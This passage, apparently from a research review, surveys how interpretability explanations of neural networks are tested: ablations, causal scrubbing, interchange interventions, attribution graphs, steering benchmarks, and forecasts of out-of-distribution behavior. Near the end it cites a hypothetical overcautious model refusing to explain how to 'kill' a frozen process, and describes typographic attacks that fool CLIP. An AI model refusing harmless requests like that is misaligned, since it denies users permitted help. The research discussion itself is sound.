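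Researchers can set the disabled parts to zero, to their averages, or to the values they take on a prompt with other names, and each choice tests a different claim. Averages preserve the information that the text is English and that a name should come next, while zeros remove this information too and may put later layers into states they never normally reach. The same circuit could score 85 percent with averages and 50 percent with zeros. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores change considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

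Researchers also run the reverse test by removing the circuit from an otherwise intact network and seeing how much of the behavior disappears. A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, removing a circuit that contains only the last step of a computation breaks the behavior, but that circuit can't produce the behavior alone.

Both scores usually measure how well the circuit fits the prompts that the search used to select it. A predictive test would use other prompts, preferably with a different sentence pattern, such as one in which John receives the drink.

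### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which the nonprofit Redwood Research proposed in 2022, turns every claim that something is irrelevant into a prediction. For example, a network might take three numbers, a, b and c, and output (a + b) × c. A researcher might believe that one part of it, P, carries only the sum a + b, and that another part, Q, plays no role. The network would output 14 for the input 3, 4, 2.

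To scrub this hypothesis, the researcher replaces P's activation with its activation on a random input that has the same sum, such as 5, 2, 9, and replaces Q's with its activation on any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers 14. If P also carries c, the 9 may change the answer. The score is the share of its performance that the network keeps across many such replacements.

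Causal scrubbing samples what an explanation omits instead of using the worst case, as compact proofs do, so it also works on networks too large for a useful proof. But a vague hypothesis can pass easily. The hypothesis that P carries "everything about the input" allows only swaps between activations from identical inputs, which change nothing. Interpreting the score therefore requires considering how much the hypothesis ruled out.

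### Copies that fail on unfamiliar inputs

All these scores are averages over some population of inputs, and a good average on one population does not guarantee a good average on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models with methods such as dimensionality reduction, which keeps only a few directions in the activations, and clustering, which treats similar activations as identical.

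The simplified models consistently matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on inputs that required systematic generalization. For example, if brackets in the training text are never nested more than ten deep, a direction that distinguishes depth 11 from depth 12 hardly varies in that text, so dimensionality reduction may remove it. The simplified model would then work up to depth ten but fail on deeper nesting.

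Friedman and colleagues found some cases where the original network generalized and the copy did not, and others where the copy generalized better. A copy that generalizes better is just as bad for forecasting, because a researcher who relied on it would expect correct answers where the original makes mistakes.

Those simplifications were cruder than a transcoder, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their transcoders. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the network's, and the difference would show only on other inputs. In one example, their graph could not show why the model refused an unusual prompt, a request for malware written with scrambled letters and odd capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

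### Interchange interventions

Replacement tests forecast that nothing will change. An interchange intervention forecasts a particular new output, which is much harder to get right by accident. The researcher runs the arithmetic network on 3, 4, 2 but inserts the activation that P has on a second input, 5, 1, 9. If P carries the sum, the network should now behave as though a + b were 6 and answer 6 × 2 = 12, although 12 is not the right answer to either input. Other ideas about P lead to other answers:

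| What P carries | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The sum a + b | (5 + 1) × 2 = 12 |
| Only a | (5 + 4) × 2 = 18 |
| Only c | (3 + 4) × 9 = 63 |
| The final answer | 54 |
| Nothing relevant | 14 |

The choice of inputs affects which predictions the experiment can distinguish. If the second input had been 4, 3, 2, the predictions in the first and last rows would both have been 14, and the experiment could not have told them apart. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the hypothesized algorithm's output after the same swap.

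Often the researcher doesn't know in advance which part of the network represents the sum. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to look for directions on which the swaps work. Because the search fits the directions to the pairs it uses, only accuracy on new pairs counts as a test.

### What an attribution graph forecasts

For language models, attribution graphs are an attempt to get partway to such an algorithm. Each graph describes a copy of the model, and correction terms force that copy to match the original's output on the graph's prompt, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and departs from it farther away. Testing the graph means disturbing both the copy and the original and checking whether they respond alike.

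In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows parallel paths. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths use approximate sizes to reach a sum near 92, and the two results combine to give 95.

If the graph is right, suppressing the feature for a final 6 should weaken everything on the ones-digit path and leave the estimate of the sum's size unchanged. This is largely what happened when Ameisen and colleagues set the feature to the negative of its usual value. The model confidently answered 98, with the tens digit still right and an 8 that looks as if the model had added 9 to 9. The same pattern did not hold when they suppressed the feature for a final 9. The model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The graph was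 therefore enough to predict which digit would go wrong, but not which digit would replace it.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific test on the same "6 + 9" feature. The feature also activates in lists of academic references, such as when the model is about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. They replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", which should change the last digit to 8, and the model wrote 1998. They had predicted an exact output in a setting very different from the sum where they found the feature.

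Some results of these experiments are guaranteed to agree with the graph. The usual procedure fixes the attention patterns and overwrites the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the weights determine a feature's direct effect on another feature, so that effect must match the graph. Only indirect effects after that layer, especially the effect on the output, can differ from the graph's predictions.

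The researchers also choose the strength of each intervention and often the layer, in many cases picking the one with the largest effect. In one case involving acronyms, reversing a group of features hardly changed the output until the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. With this much freedom, a prediction that the output will move in some direction rarely fails.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the predicted sizes of effects more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. They calculated it from absolute values, so it does not measure whether the graphs predicted the right signs, and because it compares only ranks, it does not measure whether they predicted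 the right amounts. A feature's total influence also predicted how much ablating it would affect the output better than two baselines, the feature's activation and its direct connection to the output.

Disturbing the copy and the original in the same way produced changes in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became badly wrong, more so for larger dictionaries. Over short distances, the graphs therefore predict the direction of an effect fairly well and its relative size roughly, but they don't yet predict how large an effect will be many layers later.

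### Planned rhymes

In their poetry experiments, Lindsey and colleagues turned a surprising finding into a prediction. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended its second line with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. At this point, the explanation that the model had planned its rhyme was fitted to only one graph.

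The hypothesis that the model plans a line's ending at the preceding line break makes a testable prediction. Inserting another word's feature there should change the ending, while inserting it elsewhere should not. In this poem, suppressing the planned words and adding "green" affected the last word only when done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The random sample matters because most of their published cases were selected for success. The result doesn't show that the model always plans, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

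Graphs help little when the interesting step is the choice of what to attend to. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for whatever follows "(b)" and doesn't explain how the model determined that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and added this information to the graphs.

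### Steering against simple baselines

The poem experiment tested whether certain features control the last word of a line, but it did not compare steering those features with asking the model for a line that ends in "green". Steering benchmarks make this comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives each method a concept to bring into the model's replies, and a judge model rates whether a reply contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, which is sensible because a strong push along one direction can easily make a model repeat a single word.

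Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. They did worse than even the difference in means, which is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. This gives engineers a clear reason to prefer other tools. The result is harder to interpret as a test of explanations, because the experimenters had picked SAE latents by labels that describe what activates them.

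In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that this choice accounts for much of the gap. Latents that respond to a concept in the input are seldom the ones that produce it in the output. Removing latents with little effect on the output improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three, making it competitive with methods trained on labeled examples. SAE directions therefore steer better than *AxBench* suggested, but a label based on activating text is still a poor predictor of what amplifying the latent will do. Probes have a similar weakness. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe detected a property accurately, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behavior.

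### Many explanations for one network

A successful intervention can be consistent with several explanations. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied attribution graphs to a task that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that a set of neurons raises the scores of later years and lowers those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

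The transcoder features that Goodfire found were interpretable, but they broke the behavior down differently from the older account. One feature was active before larger numbers, including a date in Roman numerals, yet its effect hardly depended on the starting year. It promoted high numbers in general, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire had selected all the features with the 1711 prompt, so they may be only one part of a large set. Both accounts describe the same behavior, but the older one is much easier to apply to other starting years, such as 1750.

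Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations can fit one network, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations from two opposite starting points, as researchers do with larger networks.

First, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 different circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each, they assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way consistent with the activations, and found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. An invented neuron shows why there are so many:

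| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The neuron computes OR if only 0.1 counts as "off" and AND if only 1.7 counts as "on". It copies the first input if the threshold is between 0.8 and 0.9. With three possible labels per neuron, six neurons would already allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

Next, they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed, for example, as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of locating the algorithms' steps in the neurons that had an interchange accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

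The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect leveled off beyond four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

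These networks are tiny and were trained on a task with four inputs, and real tasks impose far more constraints. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### The same tool with different settings

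In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied a practical version of the problem by asking whether two competent people who analyze the same model with the same software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale had in mind the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. It varied seven choices, including the search objective, how parts were disabled, the score and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main runs.

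A short program turned each circuit into a statement about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). What flips is this statement. The network and its answers stay the same throughout. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of analyses that lead to each statement, and N is their total, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

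Of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Among these, the flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree, was 0.73. The most common conclusion (41 percent) was that the behavior depends on a distributed circuit in early layers, and the second most common (28 percent) was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which the settings strongly affect. Mahale removed this and other sources in turn:

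| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.73 |
| Same score | 0.59 |
| Layers only, any circuit size | 0.57 |
| Layers only, same circuit size | 0.27 |
| Random circuits, layers only, same size | 0.38 |

In the last two rows, the method's circuits agree more often than random circuits of the same size, so the method finds something real. This contradicts a preregistered hypothesis that its circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones. But even in the most favorable comparison, two analysts would name different layers more than a quarter of the time.

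Mahale checked whether the circuits succeed on the same prompts, as they might if they were different views of one mechanism. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, almost exactly as often as they would if their successes were unrelated (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015). This counts against a single mechanism, but it also weakens the headline figure. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest ones were right on about half of the prompts. Many of the circuits are therefore poor copies of the network rather than equally good rivals. They may have passed because over half of the surviving analyses used the reverse kind of score, which is higher when removing a circuit does more damage. A rule that admitted only circuits with nearly the same answers as the full network would have excluded many of them.

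No statements flipped among the largest circuits, but none flipped among random circuits of that size either, because those circuits contain pieces of nearly every component and all lead to the same statement. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on a second model.

### When rival explanations make different forecasts

Some philosophers and researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts behavior or allows someone to control it. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but yield identical predictions, so engineers can use either to launch a satellite. Similarly, if two explanations of a network agree on every output and the effect of every possible intervention, choosing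 between them doesn't change any forecast.

A new test may still distinguish explanations that agree on all the tests so far. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetized, which only a magnet reveals. For the invented XOR neuron, the equivalent test is to swap activations. If the neuron computes OR, later layers should treat 0.8 and 1.7 alike, so swapping them should change nothing. If it computes AND, the same should hold for 0.1 and 0.8. Consistency with the recorded activations doesn't test this, so such swaps would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations. The 159 matches from the second search had already passed interchange tests, so separating them would require disturbing neurons that some of them include and others leave out.

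Several perfect circuits can be compatible, since different circuits can produce the same output. A conflict arises only when someone claims that the network uses one circuit and not another, which implies that removing the other would make no difference. This prediction is easy to check by ablation in the full network.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may change the output by activating a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, so the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other things, that such an explanation still predicts and controls the output. Both can be right because they concern different predictions. An explanation built on a dormant pathway may correctly predict what happens whenever someone repeats the intervention. But the pathway's natural activity won't predict what the network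 does without the intervention, and a monitor for dangerous behavior would need that prediction.

The two most common statements about GPT-2 small also lead to different predictions, if each is read as a claim about everything the behavior needs. If the early layers are sufficient, setting the attention heads in the late layers to their average activations should leave the preference for "Mary" intact. If the late layers are sufficient, the preference should survive the same ablation of the heads in the early layers. If both ablations destroy the preference, each statement described one stage of a longer process and was wrong about which parts of the network are unnecessary.

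## Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

Most people who use a model run it intact, without ablating anything, and want to know what it will do with inputs unlike those researchers have studied. For example, an explanation of the Mary and John task fitted to ordinary English sentences might or might not help someone predict when a model will pick the wrong name because the names are Chinese.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct by predicting whether the model's answer to each new prompt was correct. They used five tasks. Other researchers had already worked out the model's algorithm for two of them. One is the name task with Mary and John, and the other is PriceTag, in which the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. Researchers know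 only part of the mechanism for the remaining three, which are naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), and following an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

Huang and colleagues created OOD inputs by changing something that should not affect the answer, such as the currency sign or the language of the names. They deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. With Chinese names, its accuracy on the name task fell from 98 to 83 percent.

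### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

In the name task, part of the network represents whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence, and later layers retrieve the name at that position. Huang and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, and found this position variable in 256 directions around layers 9 to 12.

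Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to judge a new answer. Suppose the model is given a new prompt in which Li Bai and Du Fu, with their names written in Chinese, were working at the school and Du Fu decided to give a book to someone. The model answers "Li Bai".

1. Li Bai is the first name in the sentence, so if the model used its usual mechanism, the 256 directions should carry the value "first".
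2. The researchers take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one in which Anna and Tom are at the park and Anna gives away a ball. The answer is "Tom", the second name.
3. They copy the new prompt's activation along the 256 directions into the model's run on the familiar prompt. If it carries "first", the model should now answer "Anna".
4. They repeat this with other familiar prompts. If the answer changes as expected in 9 cases out of 10, the score is 0.9, and a high score is a forecast that "Li Bai" was correct.

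PriceTag has two such variables, one for each bound, and the researchers check them separately. The method assumes that the model answers wrongly when the mechanism breaks down. It would miss an error in which the mechanism clearly computed "second" and the model gave the matching answer, "Du Fu".

Value probing takes less compute because it skips the copying. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish "first" from "second" along the same 256 directions, then apply it to the new prompt. They forecast a correct answer if the classifier gives one value a probability of 0.97, and an error if the more likely value gets only 0.55, because the activation then lies close to the boundary between the two values.

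### Results in and out of distribution

Both methods produce a score instead of a yes or no, so Huang and colleagues measured them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC, or AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

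One baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own output. Another was a linear probe trained to tell correct from wrong answers using the activation at the prompt's last token. The table shows the AUC for familiar inputs and for one kind of unfamiliar input per task. For confidence, each row shows the best of four versions, which favors that baseline.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
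|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| | Other currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| | Examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| | Distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
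| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

On familiar inputs, the probe beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker. On familiar inputs, it scored 0.804 for the names and 0.603 for the cities.

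The city task also shows that confidence scores are less predictive on harder inputs. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country. When that country was Vietnam, the model got 89 percent of the new cities right, and the best confidence score had an AUC of 0.933. When it was Suriname, the model got 72 percent right, and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.739. The AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

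Counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer before it can judge whether that answer is correct, so these forecasts are less demanding than they may sound. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the new prompt instead of the model's answer. A researcher who reads the position off the prompt already knows the right name and could compare it with the answer. For names and prices, a short program could check the answers. The method would be more useful where checking takes a lot of work, and Huang and colleagues suggest using it to choose which test questions a person should look at first.

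The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which is seldom the case in real use. When errors are rare, most of the errors a forecaster predicts may be false alarms, even if it scored very well on a balanced set. The detection scores for rarely active latents have the same problem.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made forecasts about whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the correct answer for every training string. One accepts strings with equally many opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts strings whose brackets are properly nested. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". They give different answers for strings like "())(", which has two brackets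 of each kind but whose second closing bracket has nothing to close. The training data contained no such strings.

All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but their answers on 1,000 strings of the new kind differed widely. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. The answers of eighteen single-layer models depended only on whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule they could not have been using on the familiar strings.

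To predict a model's choice, Li and colleagues examined its attention on familiar strings. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point, as at the third position of "())(". They then searched for attention heads that, at the end of the string, separated violations from other positions by attending more to one group than to the other. They called a head that did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant strings a "hierarchical head", and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

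Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected most of the new strings, 68 percent had a hierarchical head. The other 32 percent followed the nesting rule, at least roughly, without a detectable head.

An outsider could also guess the rule from how a model was built. Li and colleagues therefore compared the head with a baseline that knew only the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. They also tried five generic attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, which make no reference to nesting. The AUC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule was:

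| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen training setup |
|---|---|---|
| Training setup only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If the forecaster has already seen models with the same setup, knowing a model's setup is more useful than examining its internals. The internals are more useful only when the setup is new, and even then the generic statistics predict as well as the hierarchical head. A good forecast therefore doesn't require the idea of nesting. But that idea lets a researcher make a forecast without first learning how other models generalize, which is information the statistical predictor requires.

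Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main-clause auxiliary to the front, and both rules give "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A head that attends to the main-clause verb predicted the main-clause rule with 76 percent precision and 85 percent recall. The published figures imply that always guessing the main-clause rule would be right for 53 of the 79 models, and predicting from the head would be right for 57. The head therefore removes only about 15 percent of the errors that constant guessing makes.

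### Removing the predictive heads

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these heads by forcing the heads to spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In the 59 question models that had the predictive head, evening out that head's attention changed the use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average.

In the bracket models, Li and colleagues flattened the attention of every head at once, and the effect depended on which kind of hierarchical head a model had. Some heads always attend to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. More often, the head attends to violations only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. Models with these "sign-matching" heads followed the rule more closely after the ablation. Li and colleagues conclude that an attention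 pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule even while making the model less likely to follow it.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the reversal appears when heads are classified by their behavior on the new strings. When they are classified by their behavior on familiar strings, as a forecast requires, removing either kind tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. The results differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to attending to violations on the new strings. The evidence that a sign can predict behavior without playing a causal role therefore comes more from the question models, where the forecast was only slightly better than always guessing the same answer.

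Even there, the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant, because other parts of the model may compensate for it. In the bracket models, flattening attention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percent on familiar strings but had large effects on the new ones. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who ablated these heads only on familiar strings would have badly underestimated how much the models depend on them on other strings.

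### Whether a forecast needs the cause

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link an inherited trait such as red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers without knowing the mechanism. An earlier version of the study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), challenged the view that only interventions can explain a model's behavior. Huang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behavior.

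In a fairly clean comparison within their own data, they trained the same type of probe on activations that carry the causal variables and on activations that carry background information. The average AUC over the ten unfamiliar settings was 0.78 for the causal variables and 0.68 for the background information. But when they reworded the name task, the background probe did better, with an AUC of 0.749 against 0.665. Causal features are generally the better choice for forecasting answers, but a forecast can succeed without them.

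Some activations in early layers also predicted correctness poorly, even though they had strong effects on the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these activations represent, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the name task, for example, knowing that a model has correctly identified both names would not help predict whether its answer is correct if its errors arise when it chooses between them.

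The two designs also support different claims. With 270 models, Li and colleagues can measure how often a sign and a rule occur together, but the result applies to models trained on the same data in similar ways. Nobody can afford to train 270 copies of a large language model, so a sign found in one can't be checked across many others. Huang and colleagues can work with a single large model, but they need an algorithm that has already been identified. Besides using causal features, their best method, counterfactual simulation, reruns the model many times and uses its answer, so its advantage over the probes may not come from causal knowledge alone.

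Knowing the cause matters most when a correlation might not hold. The hierarchical head's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on models with a new training setup, and no one could have predicted the size of the drop. If a model has been shown to compute its answer from a variable, we have at least some reason to expect that a corrupted variable will lead to errors on other inputs too.

*Inside-Out* (2026) applies causal analysis to whole models. It extracts circuits from vision transformers and uses them to derive two measures that require no labeled examples. One is for choosing the best model for a new set of images before deployment, and the other is for monitoring a deployed model as its inputs change.

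### SAE latents against plain probes

All these methods require a hypothesis about how a model solves a particular task. SAEs instead provide a dictionary of latents that can be used across tasks. If these latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few relevant ones might keep working on new kinds of text. A classifier fitted to raw activations might rely on patterns that happen to hold only in its training examples.

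In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on prompts from other populations. The classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

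In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. For eight of the datasets, they used test examples that differed from the training data, such as text in another language, text with altered names, or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often transferred worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

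With so many SAEs to choose from, a researcher could easily pick the one that happens to do best on the test data. In most of their other comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method for each dataset based on validation results before looking at the test data. They then checked whether including SAE classifiers among the available methods improved the test results. With plenty of training examples, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE classifiers. Including them did not help with few examples or unbalanced classes either.

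Labels did help a little to explain why some SAE classifiers transferred badly. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were. It ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent for materials in scientific experiments last. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024. The same change raised it by 0.052 in a second task, but a third task seemed to require all eight latents.

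Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind results that such experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might therefore not produce classifiers that transfer better. He would consider it a fairer test if people used their understanding to include or exclude particular latents, which is close to what Kantamneni and colleagues did with the labels. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the gap still counts against SAEs, because if a linear probe can find harmful intent and an SAE can't, either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAE has missed it.

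A more basic problem is that classifying inputs is different from predicting what a model will do with them. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process, and an overcautious model refuses because of the word "kill". A good classifier of harmful intent would label the request harmless, so it wouldn't predict the refusal. A crude latent for talk of killing would predict it, even though it would misclassify the person's intent. Another participant in the discussion with Marks made this point and proposed a better test, which is whether SAE latents can predict a refusal after the model has read part of a prompt.

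The SAE results are therefore weak evidence about how well latents predict answers. They still count against the hope that SAEs had found the right concepts, as does newer evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features used to build a synthetic dataset. The share may be higher or lower for real activations, but nobody can measure it directly because the true features are unknown.

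### An unexpected failure and the missing count

An explanation is especially valuable if it reveals a failure that nobody would have thought to look for. The best-known example concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for instance, responds to the costumed hero, to drawings of him, and to the written word "spider".

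OpenAI's summary of this work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". This suggests that adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and this odd prediction proved correct. Handwritten notes can cause similar errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because it had a note reading "iPod" on it.

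However, the neurons may not have been the first clue. According to the credits of the paper by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed attacks with written text once the team had discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the iPod error without looking at any neurons. The dollar signs are better evidence that the neuron is useful for prediction, because the words "piggy bank" appear nowhere in the picture. An even better test would have added other symbols of money to which the neuron does not respond, and predicted that CLIP would still classify the picture as a dog.

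Li and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how a model performs a counting task. After inspecting the model's attention patterns, Gurnee and colleagues predicted a specific way it should fail, then constructed a "visual illusion" that confirmed the prediction.

Such accounts seldom give the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that handwritten text can "often" fool CLIP, but not how many neurons led it to expect a failure that did not occur. It does report one unsuccessful search, for a San Francisco neuron, even though CLIP can often recognize photos taken in the city.

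The missing count matters because failures can turn up by chance. If 5 percent of arbitrary additions to a picture change CLIP's answer, a team that tries one addition for each of 200 neurons should expect about ten failures, even if its ideas about the neurons are worthless. If the team published only those ten pictures, they would look like strong support for its ideas. To judge whether the ideas helped predict failures, readers would need the results of all 200 attempts and the failure rate for additions chosen without looking at the neurons. Such records are easy to keep in experiments where AI agents predict the effects of prompt edits.

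*EIS XIII* (2024), an essay on Anthropic's SAE research, criticizes prominent interpretability work for relying on illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations. Its author had listed things Anthropic's next paper might achieve and estimated the probability of each. Each achievement added 1 − p points to the paper's score, where p was the estimated probability, and each failure subtracted p points. The total, which equals the number of achievements minus the number expected, was −0.74. The list reflects one critic's priorities, but the score includes failures as well as successes.

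## Comparing interpretability tools with predictors that lack them

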